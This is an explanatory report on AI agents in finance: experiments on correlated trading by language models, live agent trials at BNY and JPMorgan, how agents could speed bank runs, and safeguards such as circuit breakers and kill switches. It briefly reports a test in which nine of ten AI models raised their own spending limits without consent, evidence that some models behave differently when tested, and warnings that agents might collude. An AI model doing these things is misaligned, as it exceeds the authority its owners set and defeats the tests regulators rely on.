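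A test with different signal colors showed how copies of a model can share a mistake. When green meant good news and red meant bad, the agents behaved much as before. When the researchers swapped the colors, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, selling on good news and buying on bad, although the instructions explained the colors. The newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. In the human experiment with certain news, 3.4% of decisions were backwards, too few to dominate the market's orders.

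### Acting together without herding

Traders can all make the same trade without herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. Suppose ten traders follow independent private signals that are each right 70% of the time. On average, seven trade in the right direction and three in the wrong one, and the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten instead rely on the same model's reading of the same report, also right 70% of the time, they will all be wrong 30% of the time. The herding rate is zero in both cases because no trader ignores their own signal to follow the others.

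Hansen and Lee recognize this problem. Their result is reassuring if language models help traders act on different information, but much less so if the models also supply the information.

Even in a market with several models, trading may be less varied than the mix of models suggests. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, simulated markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added explanatory text to a layoff announcement, agents using a model from the French company Mistral increased their trading from 14.0% of their opportunities to 74.7%. Their share of the orders placed after the announcement rose from 17.5% to 57.4%, although they were only a third of the agents.

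In another study of six events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same but added one favorable and one unfavorable evaluation. This shifted an average of 21% of trading decisions from one family to another, and 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. They didn't measure the effect on price accuracy. But the result means a regulator who counted the models firms had installed could overestimate how many different opinions were behind the orders on a given day.

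Traders that run on different models can also be more alike than they appear if they rely on shared research. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) describes a system in which trading managers from four model families delegate research to agents that run on the same set of models. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, accounted for about 85% of the recorded steps in the delegated research. The managers might still interpret the research differently, but an error in it could reach all four families.

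### Project Logos

BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is the joint project with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank that Sarah Breeden mentioned in her June 2026 speech. It will compare asset managers that use language models with ones that follow fixed rules in a simulated market. The comparison is meant to show how the language models interpret information, divide money among investments and respond to constraints over time.

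According to a poster for BIS's *Project Logos*, the project also aims to find out what makes the agents' behavior correlated, whether stress and uncertainty amplify the correlation, and which interventions change it. The partners plan to produce a working prototype and a report. When the BIS last updated the project's page, on 4 June 2026, it listed the project as ongoing and gave no results.

### What a convincing test would need

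None of these experiments includes the forced sales and withdrawal of buyers that caused much of the damage in earlier crashes. In the market that Ross and colleagues built, the market maker quotes the same spread however fast the price moves, and no lender demands more margin. The experiment can therefore show that similar traders misprice a share, but not whether the mispricing would cause a crash.

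The study also had few runs, only three for each setting with market comments. If a combination of models and news causes a crash in one run out of 100, there is a 97% chance that three runs will include no crash. Researchers would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Models may also have read about the tests during training. TruthfulQA is public, and Begin and colleagues accept that shared exposure to it may have raised the correlations they measured. Cipriani and Guarino's experiment has been in print since 2009. The models can't simply have recalled its theory, since they overlooked the herding it recommends, but they may have recognized a classroom problem, tidier than what a trading firm's model would face, and answered it as one.

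All three main studies used models that have since been superseded, and it is unclear how newer ones would change the results. Newer models may respond to information more similarly to one another, as Ross and colleagues' comparison suggests. Like Claude 3.7 in the color test, they may also make fewer of the mistakes that would be dangerous if every copy made them. A model that learned to draw the right conclusions from other people's trades would herd more often, because herding is sometimes profitable.

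Broader research on trading agents has paid limited attention to such conditions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs and found that most lacked protection for at least one stage of a crisis, from anticipating it to recovering afterwards. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies that had tested agents' trades in real or simulated markets. Only 47 explicitly reported trading costs, and only 50 reported splitting their data chronologically, which prevents a model from being tested on events it has already seen.

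A better experiment would vary the model, the data and the instructions separately. Each could be the same for all traders or differ between them, which makes eight kinds of market. The experiment would need invented companies and news, so that no model could have learned the outcomes in training. Some traders would borrow, and market makers could leave the market. For comparison, other runs would use human traders and programs with fixed rules.

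The researchers could then lower the price by 1% and measure how much the traders sold and how many offers to buy remained. These measurements would give the feedback gain for each kind of market. If the gain were high only when traders used the same model, spreading firms across several models would help. Regulators would do better to focus on shared news if the gain stayed high among traders who used different models but read the same news.

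## AI agents with authority over real money

The traders and depositors in these experiments handled simulated money, but by late 2026 many financial firms were using AI agents in their real business. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own sequence of actions. Few firms expected to let agents trade or make payments, but customers had begun to use their own agents, and banks couldn't always tell whether a customer had authorized an agent.

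### What UK firms have deployed

The UK figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and that 86% of them used AI, up from 75% in 2024. The figures on agents come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey. The last column below assumes that all 105 answered this question.

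| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms | Number of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% | 84 |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% | 48 |
| Act with "conditional autonomy" | 22% | 23 |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% | 2 |

The rows overlap because a firm can run several kinds of agent. Business Quarter reports that 80% of firms have agents that support human decisions, while The Legal 500 reports that 80% have agents of any kind, most of which support human decisions.

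AI agents that firms allow to act within restrictions are unlikely to be trading. According to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary of the survey, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting planned deployments. Firms were more willing to use agents for coding, internal productivity and messages to customers.

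The respondents and questions changed after 2024, so the rise from 75% to 86% is only a rough guide, and the results don't describe the whole sector. The percentages also count firms rather than money, and a few firms can account for much of the trading. In 1987, the few institutions that used portfolio insurance were among the heaviest sellers. The two firms with broadly autonomous agents could be large trading firms or small lenders that use the agents to sort complaints. AI use is also concentrated, with ten respondents accounting for 43% of the AI systems in the survey and 62% of those that firms considered most important.

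Firms reported stronger controls before deployment than after it. Human approval and supplier checks were widespread, but continued monitoring was much less common. That is a weakness if the danger comes from interaction between agents, because testing one agent before deployment can't show how it will respond to agents at other firms.

### A few shared suppliers

Firms often buy their AI from the same companies. Lewis Silkin reports that the three largest cloud and computing suppliers accounted for 79% of the supplier relationships in the survey, and the three largest suppliers of access to AI models for 54%.

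The second figure, 54%, is the combined share of three model suppliers, so it doesn't mean that half the sector uses the same model. If the three have equal shares, the chance that two relationships picked at random are with the same one of them is about 10%, compared with about 21% for cloud suppliers with equal shares. Even if one model supplier has nearly all of the 54%, the chance is below 30%. Still, firms that use different models may get similar answers, as Begin and colleagues found when they compared models from four developers.

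A shared supplier can also break down. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank pointed to recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services as a reason not to depend on one provider. If an outage stopped the payment agents at several banks while other banks kept sending those banks money, it would collect at the banks that couldn't send it on, a danger McAndrews and Potter described in their study of 11 September 2001. Many firms in the survey called their cloud suppliers both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

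### A Treasury trade between two agents

In November 2026, an AI agent working for Microsoft and one working for Bank of New York Mellon (BNY) negotiated a trade in US Treasury securities. The companies described it as the first of its kind, according to The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade*. BNY is the successor to the Bank of New York, whose software failure held up bond deliveries in 1985.

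Microsoft's treasury department, which manages the company's cash, told its agent what would count as a satisfactory trade. BNY decided which agents could take part and what they could do. The agents exchanged proposals and agreed on a price, and BNY's software let both sides confirm that they understood the terms the same way. People then approved the trade.

An agent's price limit can become too high when the market moves. For example, a company might let its agent pay up to $99.80 for each $100 of bonds, while the dealer's agent can sell at $99.70 or more, so any price in between suits both. If news then lowers the market price to $99.50, the company's agent still has authority to pay $99.80. Paying that for $100m of bonds would cost the company $300,000 more than the market price.

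A person who checks an AI agent's trades may notice a problem, but someone who has to approve hundreds of them may stop reading each one. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader overrode most of 711 warnings with one click.

The Business Times called the trade a proof of concept and said the real test was whether the system would work at scale, across different assets and in difficult markets. One trade also can't show whether many such agents would stop trading at once when prices jump.

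BNY plans to extend the system to other negotiations, including collateral terms and repo deals, which are short-term loans against securities. Hedge funds use repo to finance leveraged positions, so agents that negotiate these terms would affect how much the funds can borrow. If many lenders' agents asked for more collateral at once, the funds would have to sell assets even if prices hadn't moved.

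### A currency exchange with no money

JPMorgan and Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, ran a trial that same month in which agents acted without a person's approval. No money moved, however. Business Standard describes a simulated exchange between two hypothetical foreign subsidiaries, one of which had to keep its euro balance above a set level:

1. When the balance fell too low, Hyundai Card's agent checked both subsidiaries' accounts and compared exchange rates from several banks.
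2. It sent an instruction to an agent at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain business.
3. The Kinexys agent checked the first agent's identity and authority.
4. If the request was within the limits, the Kinexys agent converted and transferred the simulated money. Otherwise it rejected the request or referred it to a person.

Hyundai Card designed the scenarios and set the agents' authority. Kinexys built the agents and the software that checked them, so the trial provides little evidence about how agents from different developers would interact. The agents didn't negotiate, but the companies hope to test negotiation among several agents in the first half of 2027. Wee Kee Toh of Kinexys said that technology was not the biggest hurdle and pointed to questions of accountability.

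Limits on each agent don't restrict what many agents do together. Suppose 1,000 companies each authorize an agent to buy up to $5m of euros when a balance runs low. If a payment delay triggers all of them in the same hour, they could buy $5bn in total, with each purchase within its limit. Citigroup had a similar problem within one firm when its limits on individual stocks failed to block $189bn of an oversized order for a basket of stocks.

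Neither the BNY trade nor the JPMorgan trial tested agents that move real money on their own. The BNY trade was real but needed human approval, and the JPMorgan trial ran without approval, using simulated money.

### Agents in customers' accounts

Some customers already let agents make payments. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* reports figures from the data firm Chainalysis showing that AI programs have triggered more than 138 million transactions through x402, a payment system from the crypto company Coinbase. Most were tiny payments for computing power or access to AI models, so the number of transactions is a poor guide to the amount of money involved.

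Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026 that large banks were encountering AI agents that tried to act in customers' accounts. The banks couldn't verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had consented. Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026) notes that Barr named no banks and gave no number of incidents, so it is unclear how common these attempts are. UK regulators may eventually have better figures, because the FCA has confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to serious AI failures and near misses.

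A spending limit may not hold if the agent can change it. BTC-ECHO reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models with digital wallets from Circle, a company that issues dollar-linked tokens. Nine were able to raise their own spending limits without a person's consent. The JPMorgan trial was better designed in this respect because the system that received an instruction checked the sender's authority.

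### How agents could speed up a bank run

A bank lends or invests most of the money its customers deposit and keeps only part of it in cash and securities it can sell quickly. If customers fear that others will withdraw their money, each has a reason to withdraw first. A run can therefore ruin a bank that could have repaid everyone given more time.

Technology has already made bank runs faster. When Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, collapsed in March 2023, smartphone banking and social media considerably sped up the withdrawals, according to BTC-ECHO. But people still had to see the news, decide what to do and order the transfers.

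An agent could skip those steps. Barr said it might detect a sign of trouble, or just a better interest rate elsewhere, and move the money immediately. If many customers had similar agents, he warned, a run could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks to manage their cash or for regulators to step in.

The scale of the problem depends on how much money agents manage. Suppose that:

- a bank has $100bn of deposits and $10bn of liquid assets, enough for 10% of deposits to leave over 30 days, the period used in the main international rule on bank liquidity
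- agents manage 40% of the deposits and follow similar rules
- a warning sign leads agents to move half of that money in one day
- other customers do nothing, and no new deposits arrive

The agents move $20bn out of the bank, which is 20% of its deposits and twice its liquid assets. If they move the money at a steady rate over 24 hours, the liquid assets run out after 12 hours. If they finish within an hour, deposits leave the bank at about $333m a minute, as much as its plan allowed for in a day.

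The bank then has to find another $10bn. If it can sell its other assets only at a 10% discount, it must sell $11.1bn of them, losing $1.1bn. That loss could make the bank look weaker to the remaining agents and to human customers.

The withdrawn deposits move to other banks, so the money stays in the banking system. Those banks could lend it back if they trusted the bank that lost it, and the central bank could lend to that bank against collateral. The New York Fed did this for the Bank of New York in 1985, but it had most of a day and a night to arrange the loan. A central bank could respond faster if the borrowing bank had prepared its collateral in advance.

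### What would slow the withdrawals

AI agents are unlikely to sweep up consumers' deposits any time soon, mainly because of technical hurdles and depositors' inertia, according to *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026). Some financial institutions have also restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. If agents manage only 5% of a bank's deposits, their withdrawals alone can't exceed a 10% reserve.

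Deposit insurance and limits on transfers would help as well. Insured customers get their money back up to a maximum amount if the bank fails, so their agents have less reason to withdraw it at a warning sign. The table shows the first example with changes made in stages.

| Assumptions | Deposits that leave on the first day |
|---|---|
| Agents manage 40% of deposits and move half of that money | 20% |
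| 60% of the agents' money is insured and stays, and half of the rest leaves | 8% |
| In addition, no account can send more than a quarter of its balance in a day | 2% |

In the second case, the bank can pay from its liquid assets. In the third, the transfer limit spreads the 8% over four days, which gives the bank time to borrow or reassure its customers.

These protections are weakest for large companies. Much of their cash is above the insured maximum, and they need high transfer limits to pay suppliers and staff. A company's agent might therefore be able to move a large uninsured balance in one payment. An agent that predicts the bank will lower transfer limits also has a reason to withdraw the money first.

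Insurance also doesn't stop an agent from moving money to earn more interest. If a bank pays 1% and a competitor pays 3%, matching the competitor's rate on $100bn of deposits would cost the bank another $2bn a year. Banks can pay low rates partly because many customers never get around to moving their money, and agents would remove that advantage even if nobody feared a failure. Agents that left for a better rate might at least return if the bank raised its own.

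Differences between customers' instructions could also keep agents from all leaving a bank at the same time. One agent might look for the highest interest, another might keep enough cash for next week's wages, and a third might have to stay with the bank that lends to its owner. This helps more if more customers write their own instructions. Inertia may slow the adoption of agents, but it could later make them more alike if most customers keep the standard settings.

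Experiments give no firm answer about how similar agents would behave. In the fund experiment by Anand and colleagues, identical language models made different choices until each had its own slightly inaccurate information. Real depositors are closer to that situation. If their agents also came to make the same choice, the bank's condition would determine whether they all stayed or all left.

### The official assessments of November 2026

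Officials described agents mainly as a growing risk. According to Business Quarter, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in the *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) that firms still made limited use of agents in functions important to the whole financial system. The committee warned that wider use could speed up movements of deposits and investments even if every agent worked as intended, and it called for safeguards to develop as agents gained authority.

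The report cites recent incidents outside finance as further evidence that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. It links these developments to greater cyber and operational risks, and to firms' growing dependence on the same technologies and suppliers.

Agents' trades could do more harm where highly leveraged hedge funds follow similar strategies, as the report says they do in many government bond markets. The Bank's contacts suggested that funds had helped push up French bond yields by reducing their leveraged positions, although the effects on other markets were limited. If agents sold bonds, the funds might have to sell too, so agents could contribute to a large fall in prices even if they made only a small share of the trades.

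Barr raised several of the same dangers in Milan. According to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026), he said that traders using a few AI models trained on overlapping data could react together to news, and that self-learning programs might collude or manipulate prices. He was speaking for himself, and said he was optimistic about AI in the long run if people manage its risks.

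A few days earlier, the Federal Reserve had reported that 87% of the contacts it surveyed named AI as an important risk to the financial system. According to CNA, their worries were cyberattacks, the complex financing of AI companies, and a fall in share prices if AI profits disappoint, so the figure doesn't measure concern about agents.

Officials differ on whether AI agents need new rules. In June, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said that trading agents might need them if they reacted in unison, according to *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026). Jonathan Hall didn't ask for new regulation in his speech of 11 November. The Legal 500 reports that he compared AI agents to people who act on someone else's behalf. Firms have long had to manage employees and advisers whose interests differ from their own, and he wanted them to take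 the same care with agents through clear accountability, openness and compliance with existing rules.

Hall's comparison is useful for an agent that exceeds its authority or pursues the wrong goal, but less so for the bank run described above, in which every agent follows its customer's instructions. A customer who reviewed the agent's work afterwards might have no complaint, since the agent got the money out in time.

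## Safeguards and how they have performed

Regulators and exchanges have built many of their safeguards in response to crashes. US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after the October 1987 crash and price bands for individual shares after the Flash Crash. European regulators reviewed firms' order limits after Citigroup's error in 2022.

The feedback formula gives a way to compare these measures. A safeguard can make the first shock (s) smaller, reduce the sales that each 1% fall triggers (k), or increase the amount traders can sell before the price drops 1% (D). The last two changes lower the gain, g = k / D. Most safeguards also have drawbacks.

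| Safeguard | Intended effect | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits and testing | Smaller s, because fewer mistakes reach the market | Firms that reach their limits stop buying, which lowers D |
| Kill switch | Smaller s or k, because a faulty program stops selling | Lower D if the program was also a buyer |
| Market-wide halt | No selling while it lasts, and time for D to recover | Higher k just before it starts |
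| Central-bank lending | Lower k, because firms that can borrow don't have to sell | Firms prepare less for the next crisis |
| Steady margin requirements | Lower k | Less borrowing in ordinary times |
| Joint stress tests | None directly, but they estimate g | False comfort if firms behave differently in a real crisis |

### Order limits and testing

In the United States, the SEC's 2010 market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes. Since 2018, the EU's rules on algorithmic trading have required firms to limit the price, value and size of each order, the number of messages they send, and how often a strategy can repeat itself. The UK kept these rules when it left the EU.

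The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains how firms should apply these limits. A hard block stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold. ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to get past a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. Re-entering the details would have been a bigger obstacle than the pop-up box at Citigroup.

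ESMA also expects firms to apply limits to both parent and child orders, and to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order. Knight did not make this comparison. The comparison works only if it runs outside the program it checks. Firms also need a limit on whole baskets, since Citigroup's limit of $2bn per stock would have let through up to $698bn across 349 stocks.

These controls are hard to evaluate because a blocked order never affects the market, so outsiders rarely hear of it. Citigroup's fixed limits stopped more than half of its mistaken order, but the case became known because of the small part that reached the market. A 2024 review by ESMA and national regulators found that most firms had such controls, but that practices varied and were not always robust. In a non-binding briefing on the binding rules, ESMA now says it expects firms to record how often each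 control is triggered. If regulators published the totals, outsiders could judge the controls better than they can from a list of failures.

The EU rules also require firms to test an algorithm before using it and after every material change. One test checks whether a firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. This test would expose a monitoring screen that lags when trading is heavy, as Knight's did. But it only checks whether the systems keep running, so an algorithm could pass and still sell into a market with no buyers.

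### Kill switches

Article 12 of the same rules, *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every exchange where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is responsible for each order. It can then stop one faulty seller and leave its offers to buy in place, instead of having to cancel everything.

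*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, which appears in the FCA's handbook, requires exchanges to have a kill switch as well. They must be able to cancel a member's orders if the member can't, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a regulator suspends trading.

A kill switch cancels orders but doesn't reverse trades, so Knight would still have owned any shares it had bought before using one. The switch also depends on someone noticing the problem and diagnosing it correctly, which Knight's staff failed to do. If someone at Citigroup had cancelled the orders after two minutes instead of almost 14, the sales would have been about $200m instead of $1.4bn.

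### Market-wide circuit breakers

If the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, US share trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. According to Vereckey's MIT Sloan School of Management article *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the market triggered only one halt between the first version of the rule in 1988 and the start of 2020, on 27 October 1997. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, it triggered the 7% halt four times in ten days, but it has never triggered the 13% or 20% halt.

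The market-wide trading halt is triggered only when the index falls far enough, so it did nothing in August 2007, in the Flash Crash or on 24 August 2015, when markets were failing in other ways.

The rule's main test was in March 2020. Trading resumed after each halt, and the market didn't fall 13% on any of those days, but nobody knows what would have happened without the halts. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, so the market would probably have been fine without them. Prices were falling because the pandemic was a serious economic shock, and many investors had good reasons to trade.

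### Whether an approaching halt draws selling

A circuit breaker can also do harm before it halts trading. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, prices were generally lower. They also became more volatile as the market neared the threshold, which made a halt more likely. Traders call this the magnet effect.

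It arises because investors can't adjust their holdings during a halt. Suppose a fund holds $100m of shares with $10m of its own money. While the market is open, it can sell a little after each fall and stay solvent. If trading stops and shares might reopen 12% lower, the fund could lose $12m, more than all its capital. To survive that, it has to cut its holding to about $83m before the halt, so it sells about $17m of shares only because a halt is coming. Other investors face the same risk if they buy, so they want a discount, and the price has to fall further. In the feedback formula, k rises and D falls just before the halt.

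Chen and colleagues tested the model on records of E-mini futures trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold.

All of this fits the model, but volatility usually rises when prices fall, whether or not a halt is near. The market triggered the breaker on only four days in that period, all in the same month, so there is little data on trading very close to the threshold, and it is difficult to separate fear of a halt from fear of the pandemic. Chen's own remark about March 2020 also counts against a strong effect, because a rush to sell ahead of the halts should have left some sign of disorder. A modest magnet effect could still fit both findings.

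The case for the effect is stronger in China, which introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016 with a threshold of only 5%. The market triggered it on two of the first four trading days, 4 and 7 January, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilize the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. Individual investors dominate that market, so the result may not apply to markets where most traders are institutions.

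*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looks at shares that were rising toward a daily price ceiling while the wider market collapsed. By one measure, the ceiling's pull was six times as strong when the index was within 3% of a market-wide halt. Traders in these shares were hurrying to buy, which suggests that people rush to finish any trade that a halt would interrupt. But the figure is uncertain because only a small group of shares reached their ceilings.

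Chen concludes that the threshold for halting trading should be wider in a more volatile market. If daily price changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5%, the market will close down 5% or more about once every 44 trading days, even without panic. With a standard deviation of 1%, a fall that large should almost never happen. A tight threshold in a volatile market therefore interrupts ordinary trading and keeps prices close to triggering a halt much of the time.

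Chen would also prefer a rule triggered by direct signs of disorder, not just by a fall in price. Possible signs from the earlier cases include the collapse in the number of waiting buy orders in May 2010 and the gap between the prices of futures and funds that track the same index. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, reaches the related conclusion that a halt triggered by volatility has a weaker magnet effect than one triggered by price. No such rule has been tested in a crash, and traders might learn to anticipate it too.

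Halts can still be useful. In the model, whether a circuit breaker leaves investors better or worse off overall depends on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate on mistaken beliefs. The pauses in Chicago in October 1987 and May 2010 both came shortly before a recovery. Few traders could have sold in anticipation of the 2010 pause, because the exchange's system imposed it within seconds and without warning. By contrast, traders can watch the market fall toward a 7% threshold.

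### Lending, margin and joint stress tests

Central-bank lending has one of the better records among these safeguards. After the attacks of September 2001, it let banks make payments with borrowed money before they trusted each other to pay on time. In a share market, lending lowers k because a firm that can borrow against its shares doesn't have to sell them to raise cash. But central banks lend mainly to banks, so the money may reach a leveraged fund only if the fund's own bank passes it on. Traders on crypto exchanges had no central bank to borrow from in October 2025.

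Requiring more margin in calm markets can reduce forced sales when prices fall. The fund in the opening example has $20m of capital. If its lender requires 20% margin in calm markets and raises that to 25% after a 1% fall, the fund's remaining $19m supports only $76m of shares. It holds $99m, so it must sell $23m. If the lender had required 25% all along, the fund would have started with $80m of shares, and the same fall would have forced it to sell only $2.4m. The steadier requirement cuts k by about 90%, but the fund's holding is a fifth smaller in calm markets. A lender that requires more margin in calm markets may also lose clients to competitors that don't.

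A joint stress test can reveal the gain, though it doesn't lower it. A regulator that tests the ten firms from the opening example together can add up their sales, work out how far prices would drop, and ask each firm what it would do next. Repeating these steps a few times would show the combined fall, which none of the firms can calculate alone.

According to *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England has run simulations of this kind, in which firms respond over several rounds as they learn what others have done. People who take part in a calm month may act differently in a panic. A regulator could in principle put the actual program of an AI agent into the simulation, but Breeden cites evidence that some AI models behave differently when tested.

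### The status of proposals for AI agents

By late November 2026, officials had put forward several measures for AI agents. Most were guidance or plans.

| Measure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Existing limits and kill switches, applied to AI trading programs | EU and UK rules | In force |
| Twelve practices for adopting AI | Financial Stability Board | Published in final form, voluntary |
| Reports of serious AI failures and near misses | FCA | Confirmed, to come through an extension of existing rules |
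| Framework for agents' identity and authority | FCA | Planned |
| Market-wide kill switches for AI trading | Bank of England | A question under study |
| Registration, spending caps and cut-off powers for agents' wallets | A blog by Bank of England staff | Suggested |

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. The June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) presents 12 practices as a menu, not an international standard. Four cover governance of the whole institution, six cover choosing, testing and supervising each AI system, and two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

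The final version followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, calling for closer human oversight of riskier uses and clear rules on when an agent must ask a person for approval.

### How the proposals might work in a crash

Approval rules could backfire in a fast market. If 20 market makers all ran agents that had to stop and ask a person when prices moved more than 2% in a minute, a sharp fall would stop all 20 at once. D would collapse while staff checked what was happening, much as it did in May 2010. Each firm could follow the FSB's advice and still not know how many others had chosen the same trigger. Letting agents keep smaller offers in the market while they wait would reduce the danger.

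The market-wide kill switch raises a similar problem. Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails, like circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. If the switch stopped everyone, it would be another trading halt, and traders might sell before it. If it stopped only AI agents, the result would depend on what they were doing. Suppose that in the ten-firm market, where k is $1bn and D is $2bn, agents account for some of the forced selling and some of the depth:

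| Agents' share of forced selling | Agents' share of depth | Gain after switching them off | Total fall from a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay on | Agents stay on | 0.50 | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.33 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.75 | 4% |

A switch that stops all trading programs at once helps only if it removes a larger share of the selling than of the buy orders available to absorb it. A regulator would need to know both shares within minutes, and they could change during the crash. Stopping individual programs would be safer, and exchanges in the EU and UK can already stop a member's orders after a regulator suspends trading. That works when one program is faulty, but it is less useful when hundreds of programs are selling as designed.

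Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) suggests that authorities could cap how much each agent-controlled wallet can spend, prepare powers to cut agents off in dangerous situations, and make owners register the wallets. The caps would contain a single agent that went wrong, but would not limit the total that many agents move.

A payment system could cap the total instead. If 1,000 agents each want to move $5m in the same hour and the system allows $2bn, the first 400 succeed and the rest have to wait. This gives every agent a reason to move its money early, much as traders have a reason to act before a trading halt. Registration avoids this problem and would at least let authorities see how much money agents control.

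Regulators could also require firms to use different AI models. This would reduce the part of k that comes from mistakes specific to one model, but not the part that comes from shared instructions, news or portfolios. It might also push some firms toward a weaker model. It would make more sense to measure how similarly firms' agents behave in a simulation, and to act only if the similarity came from the model.

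Near-miss reports would probably have the fewest side effects. A regulator would want to hear about events like Knight's smaller accident in 2011, when test data reached the real market. But a near miss involving several firms may look normal to each of them, so none would know to report it. The reports would be more useful if they gave exact times, because the FCA could then spot agents at several firms doing the same thing at once.

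### Existing rules or new ones

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The Bank rejected the charge that April in a letter by Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden wrote that the Bank's tests would focus on herding that could make sell-offs worse, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

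UK regulators have so far relied mainly on technology-neutral rules, which apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. The FCA is not asking for new powers over AI. According to The Legal 500, the FCA and three other regulators said in a joint statement on 30 October that an AI agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organization that deploys it.

This approach has advantages. The EU's definition of algorithmic trading already covers any program that sets an order's timing, price or quantity, even if a person approves every order. A firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. Knight and Citigroup broke rules that already applied to them, so another rule might not have helped. Rules written for one technology can also become outdated quickly. The FSB's June draft advised institutions to treat AI as "synthetic employees", but the FSB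 dropped the idea four months later. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version warns instead that agents "do not reason like humans".

Breeden is less sure that the existing framework is enough. In her June speech, she said that it was not designed with autonomous agents in mind, and that having a person approve everything an agent does is unlikely to be realistic. The testing rules, for example, are hard to apply to an agent that learns from every day's trading. A firm must retest an algorithm after a material change, and ESMA suggests treating the retraining of a machine-learning program as a possible material change. The firm therefore has to test the agent constantly or decide how many small changes add up to a material one. ESMA warns that small changes can accumulate without a test, but it leaves firms to set the threshold.

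Existing rules seem adequate for handling faulty orders and settling who is responsible. They are weaker at preventing crashes caused by the combined actions of firms that each obey the rules. This problem predates AI. It arose with portfolio insurers in 1987, and a rule that applied only to AI would leave it in place for all other programs. Steadier margin requirements and joint stress tests address it more directly, and neither requires a definition of AI.

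The clearest gap is in tools that people use outside regulated firms. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the Treasury Committee in October that AI tools which give general information instead of personal recommendations currently fall outside financial regulation. If millions of savers ask such a tool whether their bank is safe, its answer could start a run even though no regulated firm gave advice. Rathi said the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, and that this was a question for society and Parliament, not for the FCA alone.
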